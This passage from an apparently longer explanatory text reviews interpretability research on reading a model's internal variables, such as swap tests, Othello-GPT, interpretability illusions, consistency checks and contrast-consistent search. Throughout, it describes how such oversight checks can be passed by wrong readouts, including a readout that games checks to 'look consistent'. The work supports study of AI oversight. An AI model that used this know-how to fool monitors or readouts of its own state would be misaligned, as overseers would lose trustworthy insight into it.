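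Similarly, a set of coordinates that passes as "the diamond is in the room" might hold the positions of the diamond and the walls. A readout could still use these coordinates, but it would have to compute from the positions whether the diamond is in the room.

### A board game with a known state

In a board game, a short program can compute the true state from the moves, so researchers can check whether a variable found inside a network is the right one. Othello has been the most studied example. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

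In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, without being given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Probes that could learn nonlinear patterns read the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

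The researchers then edited the network's internal state until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. The reasoning is the same as for a swap, with the rules of Othello as the small causal model, although they didn't copy the new value from another run. If the network was using the variables they had found with the probe, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. To test this, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

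| Type of edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the variables to choose moves. The results on unreachable boards are especially convincing, because the network can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from similar games.

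The edits had to cover several layers of the network, because after an edit at a single layer, later layers partly restored the old board from information the edit hadn't touched. The vault's simulator might also store the diamond's location in more than one place. In that case a swap could fail even if the right variable had been found, because the simulator would restore the old location from another copy.

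Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20%. This raised the worry, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the more flexible probe might have computed the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely resolved this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could then edit the board just by adding a fixed vector for the square, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

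The network tracked the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". *How High Is 0.6?* also finds the evidence strongest for this version of the variable, after accounting for how much of the board one could predict without flipping any discs. Someone who used a linear probe to look only for "black" would have wrongly concluded that the network had no clear record of the board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven other language models also learned the layout of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a version that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Edits made with a probe from one game worked nearly as well in the other, even though the two probes pointed in different directions (their average similarity was about 0.67, where 1 would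 mean identical). This suggests the network uses one record of the board for both games. It also means a successful edit doesn't show that testers have found exactly the right direction.

A variable can pass this test without being the only thing the simulator relies on. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often settles on the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where its whole board is correct. This doesn't fully fit the common description, repeated in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. The network may be able to use shortcuts when the board is nearly full. Edits still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and something else.

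The results also depend on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. When two openings lead to the same board, this version may accept a move after one and reject the same move after the other. It also produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Testers therefore can't assume that a variable found in one simulator will work in another with the same design.

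*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) concludes from the edits that Othello-GPT has acquired a record of the board and uses it for prediction, but that calling this record a "world model" doesn't establish any broader understanding. For a readout, testers mostly need a record that the simulator uses, but they still have to show that it records the intended quantity.

### Only as far as people can predict

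Othello has fixed rules, so a program can compute exactly which moves are legal on any edited board. The vault test works because everyone knows that a missing diamond won't register on a scale or turn up in an inventory. People usually know much less about the effects of a change. Meteorologists, for example, have rougher expectations about what should happen when someone changes a storm in a weather model.

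A swap can test the variable in a scenario that people couldn't have labelled, because testers don't always need to understand how the scenario came about. Suppose a robber has used the transistor attack that no human understands. Testers can take the value "diamond gone" from a simulation of an ordinary theft that they understand and copy it into this one. They can then predict that the inventory will list the diamond as missing, whatever happened to the camera.

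But that prediction assumes the robber did not tamper with the inventory. If the attack also changed the inventory software, the inventory would list the diamond whether it was there or not, and the correct variable would fail the test. To avoid this, people would have to include this change in the small model, and they may not know about it.

A swap may fail because the located variable is wrong, because the simulator is wrong about what happens when a diamond disappears, or because the small model left something out. If testers revise the small model after a failure, they should test the new version on swaps they haven't yet made.

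Successful swaps are also limited evidence. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports a match only on the pairs tested, and Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a variable might play its role only for the kinds of input researchers used to find it. A swap can also put a simulator into a state it would never reach by itself, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses. Researchers have also shown that wrong variables can score well when the search for them is flexible enough.

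For some questions, people can't write a useful small model. Someone might ask a simulator of society whether people a century from now will be glad of the choices made today. If the answer changed from "yes" to "no", it's hard to say what else in the simulation should change, so testers would have nothing to compare a swap's result with.

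## How a wrong variable can pass an intervention test

Anyone searching a neural network for a variable that passes the swap test has a vast number of candidates. Some can reach a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that turn out as predicted, even though the network does not represent them. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and most leave a sign that testers can look for.

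### When the alignment map does the work

Distributed alignment search (DAS) limits the alignment map to a rotation of the network's state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible function of each layer's state. They proved that some map will then match any network to any small causal model of its task, with a perfect IIA. The proof rests on five assumptions:

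- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs lead to different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the small model's variables.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

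The second and third assumptions allow the map itself to do the small model's computation. Because each state belongs to only one input, the map can identify from the state which scenario the network received, then compute the small model's variables. After a swap, it must convert the new values back into a network state, and it can return one that produces the predicted answer. In the vault example, such a map could reconstruct the whole burglary from the simulator's state at noon and calculate whether the diamond is there. After a swap, it could return a state from which the scale, the picture and the inventory all come out as predicted. The located variable would pass even if the simulator computed those outcomes in an entirely different way.

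Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using a small reversible neural network as the map. Their task was comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had first tried DAS. With rotations, the IIA dropped sharply at the network's third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With the flexible map, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. The flexible map even reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

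The results for language models were more extreme. In the task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with Kristi giving something "to", and the model should predict "Juana" as the next word. The flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task, although the theorem assumes that the network can.

Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and its states. They also found that simpler maps work better after training. For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, and even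 before training began. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

An alignment map is suspect if the same search succeeds on an untrained network. The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps because a successful non-linear one is weaker evidence. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and they cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. A simple map can also miss a variable that the network contains, as happened when researchers used linear probes to look for black discs in Othello-GPT. Designers avoid the problem if they reserve a variable in advance, as they did for soil moisture in LandWM, because nobody then fits a map.

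### An effect through an unused direction

Even a linear map with a single coordinate can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and colleagues give a tiny example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A network receives a number *x* and has three neurons:

- *h*₁ = *x*, which has no effect on the output
- *h*₂ = 0 for every input, although the output would change if it changed
- *h*₃ = *x*, which carries the number to the output.

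The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. Suppose *x* is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the states (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Testers swap the direction that runs equally along *h*₁ and *h*₂, which means they replace the sum of these two neurons with its value from the source and leave everything else alone. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so each of the two neurons rises by 2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the testers had found the variable that carries *x*. But the network carries *x* in *h*₃, which the swap didn't change.

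The vault's counter of display-case openings could pass the swap test in the same way, although it should fail because nothing later in the simulation uses it. A search might combine the counter with a direction that is constant in all normal runs but would affect the scale and the inventory if it changed. The combination could pass the test, but the readout would still miss a thief who cuts through the glass.

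Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and swap only the rest. In the example, this leaves *h*₂, and swapping it does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. An effect that stayed about the same would have been evidence against an illusion. The second check is to measure how much each part varies in normal runs, which would show that *h*₂ never changes.

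The illusion also appeared in a language model that had to complete sentences with the right name. Swapping one direction within a group of neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the whole group increased it by 8%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), they replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Who is right may depend on what the direction is for. A direction that reliably changes what a network does is useful for that purpose, whatever path the effect takes. But a readout needs a variable that the simulator sets and uses in normal runs. Muratore and Mathis cite several studies in which the directions that reveal a concept differ from those that change it. The warning therefore applies to readouts even if Wu and colleagues are right about other uses.

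### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of swapping the network's entire state at the same place. Swapping the entire state requires no search, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that place.

For small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the output is the sum of two coordinates, and going from base to source changes them by (1, 0). Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the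 whole because swapping along it changes the second coordinate by about 0.35, although this coordinate is the same in the base and the source.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards making the predicted answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks and 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the whole state's effect. With this change, the median difference from the whole state's effect was 3%.

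They also examined 18,221 places inside six smaller models, and the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another place in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, but testers who looked only at the learned direction might conclude that the network uses a variable at those places when it doesn't.

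Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide the problem because it measures how often the answer changes as predicted, not how large the effect is. If swapping the whole state gives the predicted answer for every pair, a learned direction can't score higher, even if it exaggerates the effect. Testers therefore also need to report the size of the effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that their comparison doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron example, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the comparison. Testers still need to check whether each part of the direction varies in normal runs and affects the output.

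### Several small models with the same score

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in 2025 that many different algorithms can match the same network, as Sutter and colleagues note. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the small model's predicted answer after a swap, not its inner workings. Two small models that predict the same answers therefore get the same score.

Sometimes this is harmless. For the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues tested a small model that compares each pair separately and another that compares only the left pair and does everything else in one step. Both had nearly perfect IIA with the flexible map. The two models are compatible because the second is a less detailed version of the first.

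The choice between two descriptions of a variable matters more when they would lead to different decisions. *D* might mean that the owner's diamond is in the room in one small model of the vault, and that a stone of the right weight and appearance is on the pedestal in another. Both models predict the same scale readings, picture and inventory, so a variable could have an IIA of 100% under both. A thief who leaves a good replica would then go unnoticed.

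Testers can separate the two descriptions by adding a consequence on which they differ, such as a simulated jeweller who examines the stone in the evening. If nobody can think of such a consequence, the swap test can't decide between them. Testers can also repeat the search from different starting points and compare the resulting readouts on new scenarios. If two readouts disagree, at least one is wrong, so testers can detect an error without knowing the right answers.

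### Swaps that produce impossible states

A swap can create a situation that would never arise by itself. Suppose testers copy "diamond gone" into a simulation in which nobody has entered the vault. The diamond is now missing, though the door has stayed shut and no thief is carrying it. A learned simulator was never trained on such a state, so its next computations may have little to do with how it handles real thefts.

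Grant, Han and colleagues studied how common such states are in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal states for some category fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). A swap that combines the first coordinate of the state at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The researchers proved that, with enough swaps, some altered states will fall outside most shapes other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In experiments with three common methods, including a version of DAS, the altered states differed more from normal states than normal states differed from one another.

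Such a swap can still be valid. If the state has moved only in directions that nothing later depends on, the outcome will be the same as if it hadn't moved. The swap is harmful when the unusual state activates a pathway that normal runs never use. The outcome may then match the prediction for the wrong reason, as it does in the three-neuron example, where *h*₂ is never 2 in a normal run. The swap may also change the network's behaviour in ways the testers aren't measuring.

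Whether an unusual state is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final output could still mislead someone studying an intermediate step.

A large distance between the states after a swap and the states in normal runs is the sign to look for. Grant and colleagues reduced this distance by adding a penalty to the search for the variable. The swaps remained as accurate as before in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They present this as a first step toward a solution.

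Testers could instead make the altered state of the vault more plausible by copying the open door and the departing thief along with the missing diamond. But if the inventory then changed, they wouldn't know which of the three had changed it.

### Scores that hold only for familiar cases

If testers try enough candidates, one will probably do well by luck. Suppose they test 200 candidate variables on 50 swaps each, and every candidate would match the small model's predictions 75% of the time in the long run. If the results are independent, there is about a 76% chance that at least one candidate will score 90% or more. On fresh swaps, that candidate's expected score is still 75%. This is a good reason to use separate pairs for the search and the final score, as Chang and colleagues do.

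An ordinary held-out test, which uses fresh pairs of the same kind, can still miss failures. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, but IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names that hadn't appeared in training.

Tanyel and Ayvaz saw something similar with the exaggerated effects of DAS. In one set of tasks, intervening on the learned direction still had a larger effect on held-out prompts than intervening on the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could have a larger effect. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template from the training sentences.

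### Testing the tests

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested how well different measures tell right explanations from wrong ones in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They assembled ten systems for which people already agree on a simpler explanation, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a network of genes and a microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor. For each system, they wrote the correct small model and the alignment map by hand, then made broken versions. They tried more than thirty measures, including many that only compare outputs or statistical patterns. Causal measures best separated the correct explanations from the broken ones.

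The researchers then planted six specific faults, chosen so that the wrong explanation would look right in normal runs or fail only under particular interventions. None of the measures outside the causal family detected the faults consistently, and the causal measures differed widely:

| Measure | What it compares after an intervention | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | Final outputs | 2 of 6 |
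| Causal abstraction error, without testing omitted parts | The small model's variables | 4 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error, with that test | The same, while also disturbing omitted parts | 6 of 6 |

The researchers compute their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), by setting one or more of the small model's variables to random values, making the matching change in the detailed system, and averaging the differences between the two results. Sometimes they also randomize parts of the detailed system that the small model leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, randomizing them shouldn't change anything the small model describes.

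One of the planted faults was a hidden common cause missing from the small model. Without this additional test, the error was close to 0, as it would be for a correct explanation, but the test raised it to close to 1. A similar fault in the vault might be a maintenance switch that affects both the scale and the inventory. If the switch stayed in the same position in every run, swapping the diamond's variable would never reveal it.

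In most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a correct explanation from a broken one. The number needed depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the network. In one experiment, a network ranked a list of numbers, and the wrong small model failed only when the first number was the smallest. This happens once in *n* times for a list of *n* numbers, and the testers needed about 2.5*n* interventions for a 95% chance of detecting the fault. At this rate, a fault that appears in one intervention out of 200 would take about 500 interventions to find.

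These results are good evidence that IIA alone is too weak, but the CAE has limits too. In most of the ten systems, the small model leaves nothing out, so the support for testing omitted parts comes mainly from two systems and the planted faults. Disturbing the omitted parts can create abnormal states, which makes a correct explanation look worse. In one of the six experiments, this made the fault harder to detect. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the CAE can't rule out a map made complicated enough to pass. Their benchmark used maps written by hand, so it doesn't show how the CAE would perform after a flexible search.

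### When testers choose swaps as they go

In practice, testers watch the results come in, stop when they seem convincing, and look for more failures like the ones they have found. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't reliable if they stop this way, because it assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals calculated after every test, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so testers can stop at any point.

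Asiaee's method also lets testers concentrate on likely failures without distorting the overall score. Suppose 10% of the swaps they want to report on involve a faked picture. After some early failures, the testers draw 70% of their swaps in the original proportions and the other 30% only from swaps with a faked picture. Out of 1,000 swaps, 370 then involve a faked picture. If 111 of these fail, along with 7 of the other 630, the raw failure rate is 11.8%.

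To correct for the uneven sampling, the testers count each faked-picture swap as 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 of a swap and each of the others as 0.90/0.63 = 1.43 swaps. The weighted failures then add up to 30 + 10 = 40, a failure rate of 4.0% for the original mix. This is a fair estimate of the overall rate, but the owner also needs to know that 30% of the faked-picture swaps failed.

The guarantee applies only to the mix of swaps that the testers chose. Asiaee showed this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. He made simplified versions that either kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer or merged all 512 into 256. He then swapped each remaining unit between two images with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, and measured how often the simplified and original networks gave the same answer.

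| How the layer was simplified | Agreement when swapping 10% of units | Agreement when swapping 50% of units |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three versions, including the one with randomly chosen units, received a certificate of at least 90% agreement with the milder swaps, but none did with the stronger swaps. Most mild swaps probably change too little to affect the answer, so a poor explanation can still agree with the original network. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions. He also notes that a certificate shows how reliably testers have estimated a score, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

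For the version that kept the most variable units, the more efficient of two kinds of confidence sequence needed only 64 mild swaps to certify 90% agreement, while the other needed 1,141. Concentrating on likely failures raised the number from 64 to 131, so this approach is more useful for finding faults than for confirming a high score.

### Precautions before trusting a swap test

These findings support four precautions for anyone testing a variable in the vault's simulator:

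1. Choose the kind of alignment map before the search, including how many coordinates it may use. Start with a variable fixed in advance or a simple rotation. If only a more complicated map works, report the simpler attempts that failed.
2. Run the same search on an untrained copy of the simulator, as with a fitted probe. This control is necessary even for DAS, because the developers of CausalGym, a set of tests for such methods, saw it find effects in a newly initialised model. Swap the whole state too, because an untrained copy can't reveal an exaggerated effect at one particular place in the trained simulator.
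3. Leave whole types of scenario out of the search, such as every theft through a tunnel, and use them for the final test. If the testers change the map after seeing the result, they need another type of scenario that they haven't used.
4. Report results separately for each type of swap. Separate the swaps on which the diamond and its rivals lead to different predictions from those on which they agree, and weak swaps from strong ones. For each group, give the number of swaps, the size of the effect compared with swapping the whole state, and the distance from normal states.

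## Checking that answers are consistent across scenarios

Comparing a readout with labels requires someone who knows the truth, and a swap test requires a prediction of what the swap should change. Testers can sometimes do without either if they know that two answers must match. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

### The torn screen

Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who steals a diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera. The screen rips long after the robber has left. They also suggest comparing two nearly identical simulated worlds, where the tampering is obvious in only one. These two ideas can be combined into a simple test.

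Testers run the simulator until after the theft, copy its state and continue from it twice. The screen tears at four o'clock in only one of the continuations. Suppose they make 100 such pairs and ask about every run, "Was the diamond in the room at noon?" The screen tears four hours after noon, so the true answer is the same for both runs in a pair.

| Readout | Answer if the screen stays whole | Answer if the screen tears | Pairs in which the answer changes |
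|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | No | No | 0 of 100 |
| Human-imitating readout | Yes | No | 100 of 100 |
| A readout that always answers "yes" | Yes | Yes | 0 of 100 |

Each pair in which the answer changes contains exactly one wrong answer. The human-imitating readout is therefore wrong in at least half of the 200 runs, and testers can work this out without verifying any of them. A readout that changed its answer in 30 pairs would be wrong in at least 15% of the runs. It could be wrong in more, because both answers could be wrong in the other 70 pairs. For the same reason, a readout that never changes its answer could be wrong every time.

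A few labels would expose the readout that always answers "yes", since people can see in the torn-screen runs that something is wrong. Labels and consistency are also more useful together. Once people have established that the diamond is gone in the run with the torn screen, they know that it is gone in the other run too, so they can check the readout's answer there even though the footage looks perfect. But this works only for thefts that some small change would reveal, and there may be no such change for an attack that no human understands.

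The test can also be badly designed. A readout that received only the simulator's state at noon, which is identical in both runs, would give the same answer twice whatever it tracked, so it must receive something that differs, such as the whole day's footage. The runs must also separate only after the theft. Christiano and colleagues describe another robber, who steals the diamond only if nobody can possibly notice. If testers gave this robber a weak screen in the morning, he might not steal the diamond, and a correct readout would change its answer.

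### What each kind of check assumes

The torn screen is one of several kinds of consistency check, and each depends on something that people have to know or assume.

| Kind of check | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Paired scenarios | The screen tears or stays whole | The change can't affect the true answer |
| Logical rules | "The diamond is in the room" and "The diamond is not in the room" get opposite answers | The question has a definite answer |
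| Probability rules | Two unrelated events don't rule each other out | People are right that the events are unrelated |
| Agreement over time | A diamond that is there after ten minutes is usually still there after eleven | People know how such things normally change |
| Separately found readouts | Two searches of one simulator give the same answers | The readouts don't share errors |
| Separately built simulators | Readouts from two simulators give the same answers | Neither the simulators nor the readouts share errors |

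Paired scenarios can also be made without tampering. For example, people testing a weather model can rotate its inputs and see whether the answers rotate too. Checking whether answers agree over time would expose a readout that changes whenever a cloud darkens the room, but not one that tracks the camera's picture after a robber has replaced it with a recording, because the recording looks steadier than a real diamond does under changing light.

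### A suspicious correlation

Checking answers against the rules of probability can reveal a problem even when each answer looks reasonable on its own. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber tries to steal the diamond in every run. The vault stops the robber in 1% of runs, and in another 1% tampering makes the footage look as if nothing happened. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This can corrupt the memory next to it, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera.

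The simulator represents this mechanism. For plans with the unusual memory access, it gives tampering a 49% probability, and the diamond looks safe about half the time. People can see that a plan has this feature, but they don't know that it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

When the footage shows a safe diamond, a person would think that either the vault stopped the robber or there was tampering. The two explanations seem about equally likely, and each makes the other unnecessary. For plans with the unusual memory access, the human-imitating readout therefore gives a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, and a less than 1% chance of both. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance that the vault stopped the robber, and about a 0.5% chance of both,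 as expected for unrelated events.

Testers could notice the negative correlation without knowing what happened in any run. They would also have to consider innocent explanations. For example, the vault may have enough resources to stop a robber or to tamper with the camera, but not both. Even in that case, Christiano and colleagues expect the human-imitating readout to show a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator.

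### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose two readouts are each wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, and they disagree in the other 18%. When they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time (1/82). If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are wrong 10% of the time. Perfect agreement can therefore be less reassuring than occasional disagreement, because it could come from shared errors. Testers can measure how often errors coincide only in cases where they can check the answers.

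Two readouts fitted to labels from the same people may share the most important error. If both have learned to imitate those people, both will miss every theft those people would miss. Using two simulators doesn't remove this error. If both simulators predict the footage accurately, a human-imitating readout attached to either one works from the same footage and gives the same answers. Agreement between simulators is better evidence that a readout doesn't depend on a quirk of one simulator's design than that it doesn't imitate people.

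Christiano and colleagues would use a group of readouts more cautiously, rejecting a plan if any readout reported tampering. They would vary the training methods and the sources of labels, including labels from people likely to make different mistakes. They argue that a readout that does well in training but fails elsewhere is probably doing something like imitating people. A readout that reports a problem a person would have missed therefore deserves more trust than the others, even if it is in the minority. The readouts' errors don't have to be independent, but at least one readout has to detect the problem. The argument also fails if training rewards readouts for alarming answers or merely for being different.

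Canavan and colleagues tested combinations of up to 256 probes on language models. In some combinations, each probe's vote counted for or against an answer depending on whether the probe usually agreed with the rest of the group. Combining probes helped against some distracting features, but not reliably. The political statements misled nearly every method, and the only exceptions were combinations built from the directions in which the model's states varied most.

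### A readout that is consistent and wrong

When searching for a readout, Christiano and colleagues wanted to penalize candidates that gave inconsistent answers. They compare this to questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. A single witness can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two have to tell the same story without either knowing what the other was asked. Similarly, a readout processes one scenario at a time, and testers can choose the others at random. With enough scenarios, giving correct answers might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

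Their counterexample is a readout that computes whatever answers will pass the checks, which they call playing the "look consistent" game. They suspect that a false but consistent set of answers always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. In practice, people with several consistent stories also need another reason to choose one, such as a preference for simplicity.

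Such a readout might also take less computation than the direct translator if the simulator is complicated enough. The checks depend mostly on what people expect, so the work needed to satisfy them may not grow with the simulator's complexity, while the work of translating its variables may well grow.

A readout could pass the correlation check, for instance, by starting with a person's conclusions, looking for answers that would be suspiciously correlated, and adjusting them in the opposite direction. It would first have to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full simulator many times would take a lot of computation, but a much smaller model might be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine a smaller model twice the size of a person's model of the world, and a simulator a trillion times the size of the person's model. The adjusted answers might even look more consistent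 than the direct translator's, because people's expectations contain real mistakes and the direct translator does not adapt its answers to them.

Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large computational advantage. The counterexample also concerns checks that influence the search. If testers hold some checks back until the search is over, the search won't have selected the readout for passing them.

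It may also be possible to examine why a readout is consistent. Suppose one neuron represents the diamond being in the room after ten minutes, another represents it being there after eleven, and the two are strongly connected. A readout that uses these neurons is consistent because the simulator connects the two moments, whereas the human-imitating readout is consistent because it searches for an account of events in which objects stay where they are. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about this approach, but they could not yet say exactly what counts as a reason for consistency.

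### Searching by consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to find a readout almost without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. It has three steps:

1. Record the language model's internal states for a contrast pair made from each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and by "No".
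2. Subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and rescale them, then do the same for "No". This removes much of the difference that comes only from the added word.
3. Train a linear probe to turn each state into a probability *p*, making the following loss as small as possible over all the questions.

Loss = [*p*(Yes) − (1 − *p*(No))]² + [the smaller of *p*(Yes) and *p*(No)]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second part stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, but so do 0 and 1, so researchers still need some labels to tell which end of the scale means "true".

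Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies this condition, not only truth. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. If a probe assigns *p*(Yes) = *h* and *p*(No) = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. The loss is therefore zero for every question, even though the probe detects only whether the number of letters is even.

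A second theorem covers a slightly corrected version of the loss. If someone takes any probe and replaces each probability *p* with 1 − *p* wherever they want the opposite answer, the loss stays the same. So for any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they asked a 70-billion-parameter language model whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They tried CCS and two standard methods that look for the main pattern in unlabelled data. With the added words, all three methods did no better than guessing at judging the reviews. The two standard methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed".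 CCS separated them perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points, but not from others.

The researchers then replaced the random words with an expert's randomly chosen opinion of each review. All three methods learned to predict the expert's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler test, the prompt described only a character's general outlook. When the texts were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned the character's view.

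These results matter for the vault because a person's opinions also follow the rule about negations. Someone who believes the diamond is in the room will deny that it is missing. The human-imitating readout can therefore satisfy the CCS condition as well as the direct translator does.

Researchers have continued to develop CCS, for example in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter condition, searching for a set of labels that satisfy logical rules and that the language model can also predict from one another. According to Canavan and colleagues, training on these labels can work as well as training on correct ones when the training set is small.

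However, the 2025 paper describes a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects a good poem with the sun. On another task, where language models far outperform people, human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to still have trouble telling a model's knowledge from the opinions of a character it imitates. The distractions that Canavan and colleagues tested support a broader version of this concern, because the misleading feature need not be anyone's opinion. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method gave labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

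### When an interpretation makes every answer true

Mathematical logic shows how general the difficulty is. There, an interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each property. "The diamond is in the vault" is true under an interpretation if the object assigned to "the diamond" belongs to the set assigned to "in the vault". A readout that matches words to parts of a simulator is such an interpretation. Searching for a readout using only a teacher's labels means searching for an interpretation that makes all the teacher's answers true.

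Suppose an interpretation maps "the diamond" to the image of the diamond in the predicted footage, and "in the vault" to the parts of the picture that show the vault. The teacher, who watches the footage, says that the diamond is in the vault, that it sparkles and that the robber isn't holding it. All of this is true of the image. The readout always reports its variables correctly, but after a theft that leaves the footage unchanged, its answers describe the image rather than the diamond.

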